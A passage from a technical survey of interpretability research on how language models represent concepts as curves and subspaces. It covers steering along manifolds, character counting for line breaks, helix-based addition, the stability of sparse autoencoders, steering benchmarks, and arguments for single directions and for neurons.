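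They also tried to predict the activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding points from the two curves. This failed, so the mean and standard deviation do not fit the additive mixture of manifolds as two separate features and may be better treated as one two-dimensional feature.

### Learning the route without labels

These methods all need labels. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, replaced the labels with an autoencoder. Its encoder φ turns each activation into a short code, and training makes the distance between two codes match the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs:

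‖φ(hᵢ) − φ(hⱼ)‖ ≈ d(pᵢ, pⱼ).

Steering then follows the route along which the code changes least in total, with a small penalty on distance in activation space. Training needs a list of the concept's words, such as the seven days, but no labels for individual prompts and no order. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same four concepts. The energies below are comparable only with each other:

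| Concept | Straight line | Spline with labels | Learned route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The learned route does best on the two concepts with few values and worst on the two with many. Surprisingly, the labelled spline is no better than the straight line for weekdays or months. Both were confined to 64 principal components here, and they barely steered the model for weekdays. The target day was the most likely next word at the end of the route for only 29% of pairs, and a day name was the most likely word at under 5% of points. So these results don't contradict the earlier experiment, but they show that low energy is of little value if steering doesn't change the answer.

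The learned route ended on the right day for 76% of pairs, but this is weak evidence that the route itself helped. Steering along it replaces the whole activation and ends at the target's full centroid, and a straight line through the full space would end at the same activation. Oozeer and colleagues leave the comparison with that straight line to future work.

For weekdays, they also computed a route from the exact effect of each activation change on the output. It differed from the learned route by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. They take this as evidence that the encoder is accurate. But both searches started from the straight line, so the routes would also agree if neither had moved far from it.

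Training the encoder on distances between activations, without using outputs, would be closer to fully unsupervised. But in the space of the 64 principal components, steering with encoders trained this way worked no better than steering along the straight line.

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) steered between personas, which have no natural order. They averaged activations for each of about 2,000 personas, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict, and linked each one to its nearest neighbours. Steering from one persona to another follows the shortest route through these links, smoothed into a curve. On Llama-3.1-8B, distances along the links correctly predicted which of two personas behaved more like a third in 68% of cases, compared with 62% for straight-line distances. They report that steering along the curve produced more coherent intermediate personas than steering in a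 straight line, mainly where the two routes differed most.

### Separating the curve from the centroids

Each spline passes through the centroids of its concept. A route from Monday to Thursday therefore passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which may account for much of the orderly change in output. For concepts with widely spaced values, steering along straight lines between neighbouring centroids would help to separate the effect of passing through the centroids from the effect of following the curve between them. This test would be less useful for weekdays, because a straight line between neighbouring days stays close to the curve, with a minimum radius of 0.90.

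A better test for weekdays is to leave out Tuesday, fit the curve to the other six days and steer from Monday to Wednesday. The straight line passes Tuesday's angle at radius 0.62, while an accurate curve would pass it at radius 1. If steering along the curve produces a clearer "Tuesday" than steering along the line, the curve's shape between the centroids matters.

The position of a concept's average activation also matters. In tests by Appapogu and colleagues, sampling in random directions around this average came fairly close to the best flat subspaces on the smallest model, but not on the others. In the same tests, splines for weekdays scored below flat subspaces on Llama-3.1-8B.

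The energy measure also depends on which outputs count as natural. An even split between Monday and Thursday is far from every output on the weekday curve, but it would be reasonable after "The meeting is on either Monday or Thursday". Sarfati and colleagues observed something similar when the mean of the numbers in a prompt suddenly switched from 300 to 700. The model's output distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to return to the correct width. A wide distribution can therefore be a natural response to conflicting evidence, even though it lies off the curve for a fixed standard deviation.

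None of these researchers fitted a curve inside a subspace that NDM, an SAE or a block-sparse featurizer had found. Wurgaft and colleagues used template prompts to isolate each concept and steered the answer rather than an intermediate quantity such as the starting day. They list two open problems, finding manifolds without supervision and steering intermediate quantities.

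## Tracing the computation that uses a manifold

Steering along a curve can change a model's answer without revealing how the model gets from the curve to the answer. To explain that, researchers have to find which components build the curve, which ones read it, and what each does to it. They have come closest for two tasks, breaking lines of text at a fixed width and adding numbers.

### Counting the characters in a line

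Many emails and source files have a maximum line width. To predict their line breaks, a model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability. In their main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The model should break the line there because the next word, "aluminum.", needs ten characters, including the space before it.

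Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve rather than a line, even though a linear probe predicts the count from early activations with an R² of 0.985. Capturing 95% of their variance took six principal components. Ten latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, tile this curve. One responds at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. Crosscoders of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, although Michaud and colleagues had feared that larger dictionaries might keep tiling a manifold more finely.

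Removing the curve's subspace at one early layer greatly increased the model's prediction errors where a line break came next, but had little effect elsewhere. In a more precise test, the researchers changed the count in the "aluminum" example. At the last two tokens in three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activations was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

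### Why the count needs a curve

A model has to tell 42 characters from 43 without letting its activations grow very long. Suppose the points for 150 counts must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 affects every direction. We can compare a line from −1 to 1, a circle of radius 1, and a four-dimensional curve that goes around one plane once and another plane five times:

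(cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ) / √2.

| Shape | Distance between neighbouring counts | Chance of confusing two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.013 | 45% |
| Circle | 0.042 | 34% |
| Four-dimensional curve | 0.15 | 7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the line is nearly useless for this purpose. Making it longer would not help much, because transformers rescale activations to a standard length before most computations. Using 150 perpendicular directions would separate the counts very well but take up far too many dimensions. The curve is a compromise. It still leaves some ambiguity in the real model, where supervised probes typically miss the count by about five characters.

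Fitting a strongly curved path into a few dimensions has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. On the four-dimensional curve, the similarity between two counts is −0.10 when they are 15 apart but rises to 0.66 when they are 29 apart. The researchers found the same ringing in the model's average activations, the probes and the latents' directions.

### Comparing two curves

The model stores the width of a finished line at the line break that ends it, on a second curve. An attention head can compare the two curves. For each earlier token, a head computes the score

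(W_Q x) · (W_K y),

where x is the activation at the current token, y is the activation at the earlier one, and W_Q and W_K are weight matrices. The higher the score, the more information the head takes from the earlier token.

If the count i and the width k each lay along a line from the origin, the score would be proportional to i × k. It would then be higher for 80 characters in a 150-character line, with 70 left, than for 45 characters in a 50-character line, with 5 left. On circles, the weights can rotate one curve relative to the other. With 150 counts around the circle and a rotation of ten counts, the score is

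cos(2.4° × (k − i − 10)),

which is highest when ten characters remain, whatever the width. This peak is broad, since the score is still 0.98 with five characters left. On the four-dimensional curve, rotating both planes by the matching amounts gives a score of 0.74 with five left, so the extra curvature also makes the comparison sharper.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose weights do this, and named them boundary heads. A single head isn't enough, since one of them gives almost the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. The model combines about three heads with different offsets, and their summed output traces a curve along which the numbers of characters remaining are evenly spaced. Two components capture 92% of the curve's variance. Removing the plane they span again mainly affected the prediction of line breaks, and changing the position within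 it changed whether the model broke the line.

### The boundary between fitting and not fitting

Near its end, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. Adding a point from one subspace to a point from the other gives a grid of combinations, and a flat boundary separates the combinations where the word fits from those where it doesn't. In the example, 8 characters remain and the word needs 10, so the activation is on the side where the word doesn't fit.

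On real text, a boundary calculated from averages in three dimensions had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a random position before a line break scored higher than a random position elsewhere 91% of the time. Some of the remaining error comes from using only three dimensions, and some from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

The researchers also traced how the model builds the count. Five attention heads in layer 0 estimate it roughly from the number of tokens since the last line break, using an average of about four characters per token and correcting for long and short tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a ray, and the curve appears only when the outputs are summed. These five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and adding heads from layer 1 raises this to 0.97.

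This account led to a test that would not have followed from finding a subspace alone. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in files that record code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" passage diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line break prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested left the line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it badly were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and strings that diverted more attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

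Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words with more than one token. They also relied on latents alone for the more semantic steps, such as predicting "aluminum".

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (T-Tech, 2026) found similar curves in several families of open models. In the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Pythia models tested, three components explained at least 94% of the variance between average activations. The curve was weaker in GPT-2, whose largest version predicted 20% of line breaks correctly, compared with 64% for a smaller Pythia model. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) found three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that align a curve for position with a curve for target length, much as the boundary heads do.

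### Numbers as helices

Addition also uses waves of several frequencies. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that slow waves mainly represent the approximate size of an answer, while faster ones serve for arithmetic on remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined such waves with a straight line. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine fixed vectors, with weights

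a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

They call this a generalised helix. The wave with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd from even numbers.

To test the fit in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they patched the helix's version of an activation into a prompt with a different number and measured how much the logit of the new answer rose:

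| Task | Actual activation | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix preserves 86% of the effect for addition but only 66% for multiplication by 1.5, where ordinary principal components do better, so the representation of numbers must have some structure that the helix leaves out. Fitting the helix to numbers in a shuffled order destroyed the effect, so its nine functions are not flexible enough to fit just anything.

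The proposed method of addition is the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles on each circle. With a period of 10, the number 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their sum is 504 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 144, which is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

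Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them, and patching 11 of the 28 MLPs had 95% of the effect of patching every MLP. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to answer 80% of the prompts correctly. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these neurons' inputs with values calculated from the helices, roughly three-quarters of the performance remained.

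They could not isolate the central step, in which the MLPs combine two helices into one. They suspect that it uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

but they did not find this calculation in the model. The helix for a + b also explained less in Llama-3.1-8B, which probably uses other methods as well.

They also tested whether GPT-J could have added numbers along a line. The best line through its number representations had an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Small errors matter when neighbouring numbers are close together, as they do for character counts.

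### Adding months without turning the circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of questions when the sum was larger. Since months lie on a circle, a model could also find the answer by moving around it, but that should be equally easy in both cases.

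Patching gave more direct evidence. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find the subspaces that carry the answer at the last token, separately for addition, months, weekdays and hours. They then patched between tasks at layer 18:

- Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February. Such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, this was about as often as the model answers correctly without a patch.
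- Patching from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should produce 14. The output was the expected sum, or the sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it was never a month.
- Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching from them into addition produced different numbers.

Even when the model named the wrong month, patching recovered the correct sum 63% of the time, so many errors must arise when the model converts the sum back to a month. The circle of answer months appears reliably at the last token only in layers 22 to 25. These results limit what we can conclude from the circle patches by Engels and colleagues, because replacing the starting day changes the answer whether the model moves around the circle or converts the day to a number.

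The addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 6 + 8, the groups for 2, 5 and 10 compute remainders of 0, 4 and 4. These remainders fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the groups with longer periods help to choose among them.

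The drop from 95% to 86% came mostly from sums of two large numbers, so the list of neurons probably leaves out some with long periods. Steering towards another sum worked, but only after Feucht and colleagues enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* says that this leaves the account incomplete. The paper also does not study how the model turns 14 into February.

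### Training the model towards the ideal shape

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested both accounts by training Llama-3.1-8B to make its representations more regular. For months, they trained the activations to lie closer to perfect circles, and for line breaks, closer to a perfect helix. This training never used the correct answers. They then copied only the improved circles or helix back into the original model:

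| | Original model | Trained on answers | Trained on shape | Original model with improved shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month questions correct | 36.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% | 37.3% |
| Average line-break error, in characters | 13.5 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 12.9 |

The month questions went up to 95 months ahead, which is why the original model did so badly. Training on the shape helped a great deal, which supports the view that these representations matter for the tasks. But copying the improved shape alone hardly helped, so irregularities in the original shape cannot explain most of the original errors. Patching the 16 directions in which training had most changed the activations recovered most of the gain on the month questions. Training must therefore have improved something outside the circles that Todd and colleagues targeted.

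### How much of this could be automatic

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaking with probes and patches alone, but made little progress. They had not separated the character count from the line width, and they did not expect the model to store the width only at line breaks. They then used the latents, which had been found without labels, to build an attribution graph, which maps how active latents influence each other on one prompt. The graph showed which latents contributed to the line break and led the researchers to the boundary heads.

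The researchers still had to find the curves by hand. Dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only on synthetic text with known line widths. Automatic descriptions may not solve this problem, because T-Tech found that plausible descriptions of counting latents often missed what the latents count. The arithmetic research also depended on human knowledge. Distributed alignment search requires researchers to propose an algorithm, and Goodfire acknowledges that it would not have found the addition mechanism without earlier work on number representations.

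Some later steps look easier to automate. Once someone has the curves for count and width, a program could pass them through the weights of every attention head and look for a consistent offset. Dunefsky and colleagues partly automated the search for other uses of a known mechanism. They turned the output of their three heads into probes, ran them on 10,000 unlabelled text samples, and had a language model summarise the strongest responses. The results included the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, though people still selected the interesting cases.

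The harder step is to propose the right variable and generate text that varies it independently of everything else. A subspace decomposition could help by grouping ten counting latents into one object, but someone would still have to work out that the object represents the character count. Gurnee and colleagues call for unsupervised methods that detect such manifolds, and Goodfire is developing research agents to find the computations that use them.

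## Checking stability, benchmarks and simpler alternatives

Tracing a mechanism takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to check the decomposition first. One can repeat it with a different random seed or different data, compare it with other methods on a common benchmark, and test whether single directions or neurons would do as well.

### Repeating the run

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. They used the same activations in the same order for every SAE and varied only the random starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They call a latent stable if it has such a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it has one in at most 5%.

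On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable and 38% were in between. These shares depend on the type of SAE and on how many latents are active:

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
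| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Better reconstruction usually came with more unstable latents, but JumpReLU with 93 active latents explained as much variance as TopK with 80 and had a third as many unstable latents. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but in the main TopK setting it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

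Unstable latents also matter less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Switching off a set of stable latents damaged both reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. They mentioned phrases for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones.

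### Stable latents and stable subspaces

Unstable latents could be noise, or different runs could be learning different directions within the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues built a toy dataset to show that the second explanation is possible. It had 80 features with random directions in 32 dimensions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered nearly all of the first 80 in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, which is roughly the chance that a random direction in a plane would pass the 0.7 threshold. The plane itself still matched across runs much better than chance.

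In GPT-2, the leading directions of variation among one run's unstable latents also accounted for much of the variation among another run's. To judge such a result, one needs a measure of overlap and its value for random subspaces. If the columns of V and U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two k-dimensional subspaces, their overlap is

‖VᵀU‖² / k,

where ‖VᵀU‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces, 0 for perpendicular ones and k/d on average for random ones. For two planes in GPT-2 Small, the chance level is 0.3%, so an overlap of 50% would be impressive. For two 460-dimensional subspaces, which is about the effective size of the unstable region, the chance level is already 60%. The evidence is therefore good that unstable latents share a region of the space, but it doesn't show that the region divides into small subspaces that also recur. Bilinear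 autoencoders have the same limitation, since their overall spaces agreed much better than their individual latents.

The reverse inference is also unsafe, because a stable latent can be part of a larger feature. If seven latents match the seven idealised days of the week, rotating them would increase the error. Every run might therefore learn the same Monday latent, even though the days form one feature in a plane. With a threshold of 0.7, two latents can also count as a match when they are 46 degrees apart, which is nearly the angle between neighbouring days. Some stable latents may therefore belong to circles, and checking whether those circles recur across runs requires comparing whole subspaces.

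Repeated runs can also improve a dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and trained the resulting SAE briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. One could try the same with subspaces, keeping only those that appear in several runs.

### A model that has learned nothing

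*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes, SAEs and causal tests can all give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper recommends testing each interpretability finding against explicit alternative explanations and reporting its uncertainty.

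Stability can help show whether features reflect what a model learned in training. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared. Automatic descriptions of the remaining latents could still score highly, so those scores would not have revealed the problem. Subspace methods need the same control. If a method finds as many circles in a random model as in a trained one, the circles may come from the method or from the similarity of the input tokens.

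### Changing the amount of data

Two runs can also differ because they used different amounts of text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B with 5, 25 or 50 million activations, and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the reference SAEs at 5 million and usually very close at 25 million. The latents converged much more slowly. For BatchTopK on Gemma, only 2% of latents had a strict one-to-one match in the reference SAE at 5 million activations, rising to 29% at 50 million.

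The 29% is hard to interpret without knowing how well two runs with the same 500 million activations would agree. But the rise from 2% shows that reconstruction error can be low long before the dictionary is reproducible. The accuracy of automatic descriptions is again a poor guide. It did not rise steadily with more data, and it was usually higher when the researchers chose activations that were far apart instead of choosing them at random, even though this made reconstruction worse.

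Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on a fixed fraction of the data and on all of it will converge to the same latents if:

- both have the same training objective;
- the average loss on each dataset approaches the loss on the whole distribution;
- training finds the best solution;
- all the best solutions contain the same latents.

More data can help with the middle two conditions but not with the last. When latents tile a circle evenly, every rotation of them is an equally good solution. All these rotations span the same plane, so a subspace can be reproducible even when the latents within it are not.

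### Steering with points from a recovered subspace

A decomposition can be reproducible and still be of little use. *MAxBench*, the benchmark that Appapogu and colleagues developed, compares methods that assume different geometries by steering a model with random points from whatever each method has recovered. For a flat subspace, a point is

p = Lz + b,

where the columns of L are perpendicular unit directions, z is a list of random coordinates with mean 0, and b is the subspace's centre, or offset. For a curve, the points are spread evenly between the values of the concept. The model then answers an unrelated prompt while the experimenters move its activation part of the way towards the point, as Shafran and colleagues did with region centres. The push weakens as the answer gets longer. If the subspace represents animals, the answers should mention animals, and different points should produce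 different ones.

A language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for whether it expresses the concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the original instruction. Diversity measures how evenly the answers cover individual animals and categories of animals, such as mammals and birds, with up to 1 point for each. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four:

4 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/diversity).

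The harmonic mean penalises a single weakness heavily. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 0.5 give 1.14, while their ordinary average is 1.63.

Appapogu and colleagues tested ten methods on four models and six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They withheld some values or whole categories when fitting each method. The averages for Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model, were:

| Method | Concept | Fluency | Instruction | Diversity | Final score |
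|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1, one trained direction | 0.34 | 1.42 | 1.45 | 1.14 | 0.68 |
| Prompting | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| SAE latents | 0.63 | 1.44 | 1.45 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Difference of means, one direction | 0.63 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Random directions around the concept's average | 1.12 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 1.37 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
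| Five flat subspaces with an offset, including PCA | 1.50–1.64 | 1.83–1.94 | 1.41–1.44 | 1.49–1.55 | 1.54–1.59 |

The methods differ mainly in how often they produce the concept at all. Plain PCA does about as well as the methods that use labels for the individual values, but it has an advantage over the SAE and the mixture because the experimenters ran it on sentences collected for each concept and cut off just before the concept word. The SAE and the mixture learned from general text, and the experimenters used labelled examples only to choose the latents or the region. Differences in the scores therefore reflect the data as well as the geometry. PCA is a good choice for someone who already knows the concept and can collect such sentences, but it could not have found the concept in general text.

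The mixture generalized best in one case, producing 65 countries that were not in the fitting data, compared with 24 for the SAE and 26 to 36 for the flat subspaces. For animals, the flat subspaces produced 60 to 72, the mixture 61 and the SAE 36.

### The importance of the centre

Moving a subspace's centre from the concept's average activation to the origin lowered the score for every flat method. For example, suppose the days of the week form a circle of radius 1 whose centre is 10 away from the origin, in a direction perpendicular to the circle's plane. Points sampled around the true centre are close to real activations, but points sampled around the origin are about 10 away from all of them, even though L spans exactly the right plane.

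The SAE and the single directions had no offset, which partly explains their low scores. Random directions around the right centre did well only on the small model, so the choice of subspace matters more on the larger ones. Appapogu and colleagues see the small model's result as indirect support for thinking of a concept as a typical example with variations around it.

The centre doesn't matter for subspace patching, because the patch adds P(h_other − h) and any offset shared by both activations cancels. A subspace can therefore pass a patching test and fail this benchmark only because it lacks a centre. Anyone who wants to steer with a subspace from an SAE or neighbor distance minimization should estimate its centre separately.

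### Curves and prompts

Splines need an ordered concept, and Appapogu and colleagues tested them only on days. The table compares them with the best flat subspace and with simply asking the model to include a day in its answer:

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.87 | **1.86** | **1.80** |
| Best flat subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Spline through all seven days | **1.93** | 1.71 | 1.73 |
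| Spline with some days withheld | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |

The full spline has the best score on Gemma and narrowly beats the flat subspaces on Qwen, but it had all seven days, while the flat methods had only some. When days are withheld from the spline too, it ties on Gemma and loses on the other two models. So the benchmark shows that curves can steer very well when all the values are available, but it gives little evidence that following the curve is better than sampling from a flat subspace around it.

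Prompting was weak on Gemma-3-1B but beat every other method on the larger models when averaged over the concepts. If the aim is only to make a capable model talk about animals, a prompt is simpler and works better. A subspace is worth using only for other purposes, such as explaining a mistake or changing an intermediate quantity that a prompt cannot control.

### What a steering score leaves out

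A method could store the average activation for each day, sample from those seven points and get an excellent score. The benchmark doesn't check whether points between Monday and Wednesday produce Tuesday, so it cannot distinguish an ordered curve from a list of values. It also doesn't test whether the model uses the subspace when nobody is steering it, or how much of an ordinary activation the decomposition explains. People chose all six concepts in advance, so the benchmark doesn't reward discovering a feature nobody thought of.

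The measured scores are also limited because they depend on a language model's judgements, on one layer in each model and on tuning the steering strength. Concept and instruction scores tend to move in opposite directions because steering strongly towards a concept makes it harder to keep the output on the original topic.

A direction that steers a model successfully may not correspond to a feature. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026), Hewitt reports two results that the hypothesis does not predict. One trained direction steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how far the activation moved along it. Two other trained directions each produced one behaviour but together produced an unrelated third.

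One objection is that gradient descent can find unnatural directions, much as it finds dormant pathways in patching. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good definition of "natural", and that averages of activations are odd objects too. He acknowledges that the result doesn't rule out some directions having one consistent meaning. The same caution applies to subspaces, because a block-sparse featurizer also treats the length of a block's coordinates as the strength of a feature. An investigator should test several distances and combinations before interpreting a direction or a subspace.

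### The case for single directions

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the strongest recent argument for treating features as single directions. It assumes that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M, with non-negative weights. If all combinations of K directions occur with enough variety, this set is essentially unique. Any smaller set that also reconstructs every activation exactly must use at least 2K directions for some activations.

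One of their examples is a person who often sees a tree beside a pavement and invents a single word for the pair. The word is efficient until the person sees a tree alone and has to describe it as the pair without the pavement. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are better once both occur in many combinations.

They then show that SAEs of increasing size should recover more and more of these directions, starting with the most common. They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents:

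- About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every one of five larger SAEs.
- SAEs trained on five different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features with each other. For PCA directions, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.
- For geography, species and word prefixes, the two largest sizes were best at recovering both broad and specific features. Some broad features had disappeared at intermediate sizes and then returned.

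These results are hard to explain if SAE latents are arbitrary. They also fit the finding that many latents in GPT-2 reappear in nearly every run. But the theory excludes the features that people need subspaces for. It requires any 2K of the directions to be linearly independent, and any three directions in a plane are dependent. Directions for the seven days of the week that lie in one plane therefore break the assumption, and so do two latents for opposite ends of an axis. Days are also mutually exclusive, so they don't occur in every combination.

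The two accounts can therefore both be right about different features. A direction suits a feature such as "mentions tennis", which can be present or absent alongside almost anything else, while a subspace suits ordered, mutually exclusive values such as the days of the week. The accounts do conflict over a stable Monday latent, which Peng and colleagues would count as a basic feature and the subspace account treats as one value of a larger feature. Finding the latent again in a larger SAE would not settle this, but steering between the days could, because only the subspace account predicts that the points in between are meaningful.

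An investigator should try the simpler model first. If one direction works as well as a plane for predicting and changing the output on new inputs, the plane adds nothing. Description length is one way to weigh a better fit against the extra coordinates it requires.

### The case for neurons

Using neurons as the units of analysis requires no second network. A neuron's positive and negative activations can have different roles, so Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main role, another 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These estimates depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single role.

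According to Cammarata, a neuron's apparently unrelated meanings usually come from its history. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If superposition were the cause, separating the meanings would require a tool such as an SAE.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. After the neurons' strong activations were removed, simulating them from the descriptions recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored.

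The model still uses many neurons. inneratom-ai points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is always on. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. Under the same limit on the loss, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) questions how far such results extend beyond the texts tested, since one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

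Far fewer neurons may be enough to explain individual predictions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing circuits. Shone and Dunlap found that the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A fact usually depends on many neurons, but these generally represent related concepts. In their second article, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

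### Where neurons and subspaces conflict

Much of this debate concerns MLP neurons rather than the residual stream. Each MLP neuron has its own nonlinearity, which is a good reason to study its value separately. The residual stream has no such privileged coordinates, and attention heads write to it without using neurons. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads build the curve that represents character counts, so a complete list of neurons would leave it out.

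Where neurons write a feature, the two descriptions may be compatible. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) reports that the days of the week share a core set of neurons, while other neurons are exclusive to particular days and promote or suppress them. If the core neurons add a vector c and the neurons for day i add eᵢ, the total is c + eᵢ, where c would give the centre of the days and eᵢ the position of day i around it. This would explain why the offset matters so much for steering, but nobody has shown that the circle arises this way.

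Accurate descriptions of neurons could still miss such a shape, as the labels of the temperature latents did. The 28 neurons involved in Llama's addition make sense only as a group.

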